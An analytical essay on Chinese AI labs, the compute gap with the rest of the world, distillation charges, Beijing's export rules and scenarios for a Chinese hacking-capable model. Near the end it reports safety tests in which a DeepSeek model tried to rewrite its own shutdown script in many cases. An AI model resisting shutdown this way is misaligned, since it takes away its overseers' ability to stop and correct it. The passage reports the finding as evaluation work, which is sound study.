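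Zhipu gave subscribers to its coding plan access to GLM-5.4, which can also interpret images, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Zhipu's managers expected to release GLM-5.5 in December with about three trillion parameters, four times as many as the current base model, according to 吕's *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (2026). That would bring Zhipu up to Moonshot's scale.

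In the most recent estimate in days, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro had matched a closed American model within 93 days. That is about half of Schneider's estimate of six months, but the figure depends on which American model one chooses, and the same article put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models. Six months is a reasonable summary of this evidence, though Chinese models are much closer in some kinds of coding than in science.

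### Why Schneider cares more about compute

Schneider thinks compute is a better thing to watch over the long term than the lag. Rivals can copy a model, steal its weights or hire people to produce similar training data, so he expects advantages in research and data to even out. Chips are much harder to copy. He estimates that the rest of the world has ten to 13 times as much compute as China and expects that ratio to hold for the next five years. He bases the forecast on counts of factories and chipmaking tools, comparing TSMC, Samsung and Intel with Huawei and SMIC. He said ChinaTalk had "run the numbers" but gave no breakdown on the podcast.

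Suppose that Chinese models are as capable as those elsewhere, that the rest of the world has 100 units of compute and China has ten, and that each agent needs one unit. The rest of the world can then run 100 agents and China ten. At a ratio of 13 to one, China could run fewer than eight. Schneider applied the same reasoning to hacking. Even if Moonshot's next model were as good as Anthropic's, China's Ministry of State Security would have at most a tenth as many chips to run it on.

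This calculation assumes that both sides use the same share of their chips to run models and that each task takes the same amount of computing. The second assumption could be wrong in either direction. Using fewer experts at a time saves computing on each token, but some Chinese models need a lot of tokens. K3.1 Pro produced 150 million tokens on the older version of the index, against a median of 87 million for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

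The ratio also compares China with the rest of the world, not with the United States. The rest of the world has nearly five times as many people as China, so ten to one is only about two to one per person. A ratio between the United States and China would be more useful for judging their rivalry, but Schneider did not give one.

The ratio also depends on whether data centres that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia count as Chinese or foreign. Schneider told the Council on Foreign Relations that his ratio covered what China's AI industry "has access to", which should include them. On the ChinaTalk podcast, he spoke of compute "outside of China" and "inside China", which would make them foreign. The difference could be large. If Chinese companies rented five of the 100 foreign units in the example above, the ratio by access would be 95 to 15, or about six to one.

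Chinese models that run on foreign clouds still compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. When Microsoft's cloud runs Kimi for an American company, the chips and the productivity gain are both outside China, so Schneider can fairly count those agents as part of the rest of the world. But as Mallaby pointed out, China's chip shortage does not protect American labs from a Chinese model that runs on American chips.

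### If compute decides, why has the gap not widened?

Zakaria told Schneider in July that the case for American chip export controls assumes Chinese models will fall further behind for lack of compute, yet K3 and GLM-5.2 had come closer. He wondered whether Chinese labs were making up the difference with compute rented in Malaysia, or whether the theory was just "cope".

Schneider answered that compute matters as much for the business as for training. Training a model takes far less compute than serving it to millions of users, so a lab with good researchers can stay close to the leaders and still lack the chips to earn much from its work. He said Anthropic was worth about a trillion dollars partly because it had enough compute to sell what it built.

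Zhipu's shortage of compute in February supports him, but with this answer he also gives up part of the original theory. If a lab needs only modest compute to stay six months behind, the ratio is a poor guide to how good Chinese models will be. The October scores reopen the question but don't settle it. The gap grew when the tests changed, so the larger gap may have been there all along.

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, could also explain how a lab with fewer chips keeps up. The Trump administration accused Moonshot of distilling American models. Schneider recalled posts by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios, and summed up their message as "We saw you distilling". Schneider cited no evidence for the accusation, and neither he nor Mallaby gave Moonshot's side.

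ChinaTalk's account of K2 shows why such a charge is hard to judge from outside. Moonshot needed a model to simulate users and tools. This was distillation if the model belonged to an American company, and ordinary synthetic data generation if it was Moonshot's own. Sung wrote only that "the model" had generated the scenarios, without saying whose model it was.

Mallaby objected that "everybody distills everybody" and said that the American start-up Thinking Machines had distilled a Chinese model. Schneider replied that he would let his brother take $20 from his wallet, but not a stranger on the subway. That comparison explains why Washington is angrier at Moonshot than at an American company, but it does not show that distillation accounts for K3's quality. If distillation does account for it, American labs could widen the gap by guarding their outputs better. Schneider, who had just paid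 Moonshot $20 to try K3, listed stronger measures the government could take, including sanctions, lawsuits and a ban on paying the company.

### What cheap models do to American labs

Mallaby saw open Chinese models as a counterweapon to American export controls. By offering something good enough at a low price, Chinese labs could take away the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic need for research. Schneider agreed that this was a "significant long term threat", but thought it depended on how many customers really needed the best model. Lily Ottinger said that existing models were already good enough for many tasks.

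Zakaria went further, arguing that if customers stop caring about the difference between the best American model and the second-best Chinese one, they will choose the cheaper one, and then neither the closed labs nor the open ones can make money. Someone would have to keep the developers on "life support". Schneider replied, "I think they'll figure it out."

He expected American labs to defend themselves by cutting prices, and there are signs that they have. K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which Willison noted was the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. But some models use many more tokens to finish a job, so price per token can mislead. K3.1 Pro cost $2.11 per task on the old index, while Sol cost $1.27 per task on the new index and scored nine points higher than K3.1 Pro on it. The tasks differ, so the costs are not strictly comparable, but K3.1 Pro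 no longer looks like a bargain beside Sol.

The pressure is greater among cheaper models. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash* puts the cost of this Zhipu model from August 2026 at nine cents per task, with a score of 57 on the version of the index then in use. In June, GLM-5.2 had cost about 46 cents per task and scored lower. Artificial Analysis classed GLM-5.3-Flash as proprietary, so Chinese labs can also undercut American ones without releasing their models' weights.

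Schneider does not think a loss for American labs would necessarily be a loss for the United States. Without large profits to reinvest, the labs would develop new models more slowly. But the world outside China would still have ten times China's compute, and its businesses could run their agents without paying the labs' margins. This is probably the best use of his compute argument, though he leaves out the possibility that AI will soon do much of the research itself. Zakaria suggested that models could then improve every week and customers would keep paying for the newest one.

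### Would exported models make countries depend on China?

Mallaby compared China's free models to the Belt and Road Initiative, Beijing's programme of building ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad. Schneider found the analogy "kind of weird". A port or railway ties a country's trade to China for decades, and whoever runs it can charge a toll. A country that has downloaded a model can modify, distil or replace it, and has no obligation to its developer. Schneider contrasted this with telecoms networks, where a country that gives up on Nokia and buys from Huawei is locked in.

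China could make other countries more dependent on it by exporting data centres along with its models, but Schneider doubts it will have the chips to spare, because each Huawei chip is worth more to China at home than in a data centre in Zambia. He says Europe might be an exception if Chinese companies could earn more there. He also thinks governments wary of relying on America would rather build their own models than rely on China, though he admits they might lack the engineers.

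Switching between models can be easy. Willison tried K3.1 Pro with a command that works with any service compatible with OpenAI's interface. But switching is harder once people have built on a particular model. Cursor trained Composer 2 on top of Kimi and would have to repeat much of that work to switch to another base model. A ministry that has adapted its software and trained its staff around one supplier's model would have similar work to redo.

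Besides releasing weights, Chinese companies help other countries build AI systems. Ottinger learned on her tour that one company was helping Kazakhstan build a national system, and Zhipu has earned money from similar projects in Malaysia and Singapore. A supplier that installs and maintains such a system has a continuing relationship with the government that uses it, so these contracts resemble the Belt and Road more than free downloads do. Schneider's argument holds for the weights alone, but he underrates the influence that Chinese companies could gain from these contracts, even without supplying the chips.

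## What will the Chinese state do as the models grow more dangerous?

Beijing has so far let Chinese labs publish their best models with little interference. On a ChinaTalk podcast in July 2026, Schneider called its attitude "live and let live" and contrasted it with the state's treatment of Jack Ma, the ride-hailing firm Didi and the private tutoring industry. He doubted this would last once a Chinese model could hack as well as Mythos.

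### How regulators deal with the labs now

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, replied that the state had not always been so relaxed. In 2023, companies held back new models for three to six months while officials wrote a regulation on generative AI and worked through the first approvals. Those approvals were effectively licences, but they have since become more like a registration, though it takes many hours of staff time.

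Before releasing a model, a company runs a set of tests and sends the results to the CAC, China's main AI regulator. It also gives officials accounts and API access to try the model, but has not had to hand over the weights. Most of the work concerns political and social content, because the CAC wants models to follow the same censorship rules as the rest of the Chinese internet. When Sheehan spoke, the required tests did not cover hacking. Companies don't repeat the full set for every update, so the official register lists far fewer models than the labs have published.

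On paper, a lab could therefore meet every requirement and still release a dangerous model. Sheehan thought no sensible company would try, because the CAC talks to the labs all the time. A year or two earlier, it was calling in their policy staff every week, once to talk about the Hollywood writers' strikes. Kevin Xu, the other guest, said no Chinese company had ever released a model to the public without telling the regulators first. Schneider brought up Didi, which listed its shares in New York after officials had told it not to. Xu dismissed the comparison, but Didi's listing shows that a big Chinese company will sometimes ignore informal advice when enough money is at stake.

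Lily Ottinger said on another ChinaTalk podcast that month that she came back from her tour of the labs thinking they make their models exactly as safe as the law requires. They are short of compute and don't want to spend it on anything optional. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, describe a similar attitude among the developers they met at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Several developers blamed American chip controls, arguing that a lab without enough compute will test its models less thoroughly. That is plausible, but it also suits companies that want the controls lifted.

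Zhipu has promised more than Chinese law requires. It signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, promising to define the level at which risks become intolerable and not to release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. But the commitments are voluntary, and Sheehan said Chinese companies generally test for extreme risks much less, and less skilfully, than American ones.

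There is also no obvious public body to do the testing for them. Paul Triolo, a contributor to the Shanghai report, thinks the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory is perhaps the most capable evaluator in the country, but he found little public evidence that it can demand to see a company's model before release.

### The mixed signals of July 2026

On 7 July, Reuters reported that officials had spent months talking with leading technology companies about whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models. The talks covered open and closed models, including some not yet released. Officials also discussed making the theft or leak of proprietary AI an offence under the national security law. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* named Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu among the companies involved. The options ranged from light registration for basic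 tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, and officials had not yet chosen.

As Sheehan remembered the report, the officials who took part came from the Commerce Ministry and the state planning agency, not from the CAC. The Commerce Ministry runs export controls and doesn't test models. It once added recommendation algorithms to its control list, which gave it a veto over the sale of TikTok. Sheehan suspected that it might now want a similar veto over model weights.

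On about the day of the Reuters report, a Chinese official praised open source at a United Nations meeting in Geneva. Around the same time, MiniMax's chief executive promised one per cent of the company's market value to support open source, and a memo appeared on social media in which Zhipu's founder committed his company to it. Schneider thought the two company leaders might be trying to resist officials who wanted restrictions.

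Xi Jinping made his first appearance at the Shanghai conference on 17 July and called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some American AI investors whom Schneider met wished their own president could offer the world such a vision.

The speech reminded Schneider of Xi's address to the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2017, just before Donald Trump took office, in which Xi presented China as a defender of open trade. Schneider says that within weeks China was using trade to punish South Korea for hosting an American missile-defence system, and that it later put similar pressure on Japan and Australia. He concludes that Xi abandons his promises to foreign audiences once a security interest is at stake. But China kept trading with the world after Davos and punished only particular countries over particular disputes, so the precedent suggests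 Beijing would restrict a few dangerous models and leave the rest alone.

Schneider's colleagues thought Xi was also speaking to people at home. Ottinger heard reassurance for Chinese researchers who feared a crackdown like the one on Jack Ma, while Aqib Zakaria heard a warning to labs that wanted to close their models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, gives more weight to Xi's second theme, which was keeping AI secure and controllable. He points out that Chinese leaders routinely insist on both development and security. In his view, Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

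### Three scenarios for a Chinese Mythos

The day after Xi's speech, ChinaTalk published three scenarios about an imaginary Zhipu model, GLM 6, that can hack as well as Mythos.

In Zakaria's scenario, Zhipu announces GLM 6 and publishes the weights within hours. Security experts discover what the model can do a few days later, when it is too late to withdraw it. Chinese companies suffer attacks, but foreign businesses rush to adopt the model and Beijing decides to accept the damage. Beijing then starts checking later models for hacking ability before their release.

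Ottinger imagines a Chinese version of Project Glasswing. In this scenario, Zhipu finds in its own tests that a model is dangerous and takes it to the CAC, which lets ministries and big state companies repair their systems first. Meanwhile, the Ministry of State Security uses the model to look for ways into foreign systems. Provincial governments and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei get access two months later, and other Chinese firms some months after that. The public gets only the weights of a weakened version. The process is slow because no official wants to be blamed for what happens after a release.

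In Irene Zhang's scenario, which goes furthest, the state takes the full model for its own use, including defence, and pays Zhipu well to keep adapting it. Everyone else gets a weakened version. Beijing avoids provoking the United States and uses the model against less prepared countries.

| Author | Open release | Staged access | Kept by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
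| Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |

Schneider doubts that Xi would nationalise a lab, because he thinks Xi learned from the crackdown on technology companies that the state can't produce such breakthroughs itself. He expects tighter rules and small state shareholdings over the next two years. Zakaria thought an open release more likely after Kimi K3 came out without any fuss. He also noted that the state could seize an exceptional model only if it knew in advance that the model was exceptional, and the lab would probably have to tell it.

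Ottinger thinks the Party wants Chinese developers to have the best tools, but she worries that everyone qualified to brief the leadership on the risks also has a stake in the AI race. She also sees a practical obstacle to her scenario. Anthropic was not helping a serious rival when it shared Mythos with Microsoft, but almost every large Chinese technology company trains its own models. Xu added that a government agency would have to choose the recipients, whereas Anthropic had chosen its own.

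Zhang bases her forecast on history. China built its first nuclear weapons and satellite in secret, and under Mao it hid industrial cities in the remote west. She argues that a model would be easier to hide, since nobody outside China knows how much compute it has, though a secret project would be harder to staff because China's best researchers are few and know one another. She also found a CAC document from October 2025 that forbids officials from putting state secrets into AI models not cleared to handle them, which implies that some models are cleared.

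It will be difficult to tell whether Ottinger or Zhang was right, because the public gets a weakened model in both scenarios. The main difference is what the government does with the full model. Zhang wrote that "we won't find out" if her scenario comes true.

### Would Beijing let such a model out?

Schneider's case for some kind of restriction rests on who gains and who loses from openness. Publishing powerful models brings China good publicity and hurts American labs, but these benefits are spread thinly across the state. The harm falls on security services that do not want to share hacking tools with the world. Schneider adds that Xi likes "assassin's maces", surprise weapons against a stronger opponent, and would not give one away for publicity. His argument underrates the labs, which gain a lot from openness and talk to regulators regularly.

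Xu replied on the podcast that it would hardly matter whether such a model was open or closed, because the largest models need so much hardware that governments could police the few companies able to run them. He compared open weights to lights in a dark park, since anyone can inspect a published model and find its faults.

Schneider answered that people already smuggle Nvidia chips and could put 20 of them together to start defrauding grandmothers by telephone. Xu thought they would need many more, and spoke of clusters of over 10,000. Zakaria's estimate that a dozen chips can run Kimi K3 supports Schneider's view. A dozen chips would not support a long campaign against many targets, but they might be enough for a criminal gang. Schneider also said that such a gang needn't own any hardware, since he expects some cloud companies to be no more careful about their customers than Standard Chartered,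 the bank that helped Iran evade sanctions for years.

They also disagreed about safeguards. Schneider said a company could stop users of its API from hacking, but would find it harder to restrain or trace people who had downloaded the weights. Xu replied that the safeguards on closed services can fail too. Schneider's own example supports him, since it involved the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram asking ChatGPT, a closed service, how to overrun a garrison. Sheehan agreed that closed services fail, but said their owners watch them constantly, and nobody can watch a downloaded model in the same way.

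Sheehan's own reason for doubting a broad clampdown was diplomatic. Since 2023, Beijing has told other countries that the United States wants to keep AI from them and that China wants to share it. He expected that if Beijing had to slow open releases, it would call the delay a security check and keep presenting China as the open country. Security specialists had also told him that the danger might be temporary. Hacking would cause chaos at first, but defenders could use the same models to find and repair the flaws. In that case, China could protect its own systems before publishing the weights.

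Schneider asked what would happen if new dangers kept appearing. A two-month delay might become six months, and the case for release would weaken each time. He imagined an official's memo reporting that separatists abroad had used a GLM model to steal and publish Party documents. In 2012, *The New York Times*' reporting on the wealth of Chinese leaders' families, which involved no hacking, had been enough to change how officials thought about foreign news.

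Webster doubts that dissidents will be the trigger, because anyone trying to organise people inside China would have to get past identity checks and surveillance. That does not answer Schneider, because the separatists he describes are abroad and only need to publish what they find. Webster's point about timing is more persuasive. Chinese labs are about six months behind American ones, so officials can watch what goes wrong in America and stop a particular release if they need to. They could also require labs to remove dangerous material from the training data, which would be less drastic than banning open weights.

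### The export rules of October

The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) sought a say over model exports, much as Sheehan had guessed. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint announcement with the science ministry on 16 October, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list, including some for large models and agents, and gave the public until 15 November to comment. It also required companies, immediately and until the final list takes effect, to register with MOFCOM before they transfer or license any of these technologies abroad.

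The draft is lenient toward open models. Technology that is already public stays off the list. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said a lab that wants to publish something new would get an automatic licence almost as soon as it applied. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and APIs without a licence. But installing a restricted model on machines abroad would count as an export, which could affect Zhipu's work in Malaysia and Singapore.

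The ministry wants to be much stricter about hacking. It proposed banning the export of technology that AI uses to generate and alter malicious code, and requiring licences for AI that helps find software flaws. A Mythos-level model can do both. If officials decided the ban covered such a model, the promise of automatic licences would not help the lab that made it.

Registration moved quickly at first. On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). In The Straits Times, Catherine Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply of open models, but was not doing so. Two weeks before the draft appeared, Fedasiuk had predicted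 in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* (2026) that China's most powerful models would not stay free to download. The rules make such a restriction easier to enforce but don't yet require it.

### What the labs have done themselves

Chinese labs still release strong models, such as GLM-5.3, with open weights. According to Webster, Alibaba published the weights of its top Qwen 3.8 model in the summer but kept Qwen4-Max closed in November. The lab leaders whom Graylin and colleagues met in July said the government was not pressing them to close their models, and they attributed Alibaba's earlier closed releases to business reasons.

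On 3 December, DeepSeek published a 12-page policy that makes open release harder for its most capable models, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported. A model approved for DeepSeek's own online service will need separate approval before the company publishes the weights. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that DeepSeek will compare each model it considers releasing with the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed ones, which should help it judge how much a release would add to what hackers already have.

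DeepSeek's policy came about a week after Concordia AI, which evaluates models for safety, published tests of a DeepSeek model. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of cases without the provider's safeguards and in 12 per cent with them. Anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave out such safeguards, so the higher figure applies to an open release. DeepSeek's policy and Moonshot's decision to cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro both go well beyond the content tests that Sheehan described. Ottinger's impression that labs do only what the law requires may already be out of date for these two companies.

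By early December, there was still no good public evidence that a Chinese model had reached Mythos level. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie had told Elon Musk in June that one would do so before the end of the year, while the American think tank IAPS expected it in February 2027. An American and British government analysis cited by Webster found that the best Chinese models were well behind the best American ones at hacking, but that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks. Schneider responded "Sure. Good luck with that" to the security company Qihoo 360's claim that it has a Mythos-class product and is sharing it with only a handful of organisations.

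### What can Washington and Beijing agree on?

Two or three years before the July podcast, Schneider expected Beijing to dismiss AI safety as a Western plot to slow China down. On the podcast, he admitted that this "has definitely not happened," which made him more hopeful about talks between the two governments. Sheehan had shared the fear. On his first trip to China, in 2008, he saw a state newspaper whose top headline called climate change a Western plot, but China's own scientists later persuaded the leadership that the problem was real.

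Sheehan still expected little from the talks. He said both governments will use the best models to spy on each other but want to keep them away from criminals and terrorists. Open weights make even that difficult, because Chinese labs benefit from publishing them and the big American ones mostly don't. Before Trump and Xi met in September, Hall (2026) observed in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the popularity of Chinese open models exposes the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. Sheehan thought the most useful step would be for the United States to show China how to test models for dangerous abilities.

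After the September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Thorbecke reported in December, while the Chinese account repeated what Xi had said in Shanghai about keeping AI under human control.
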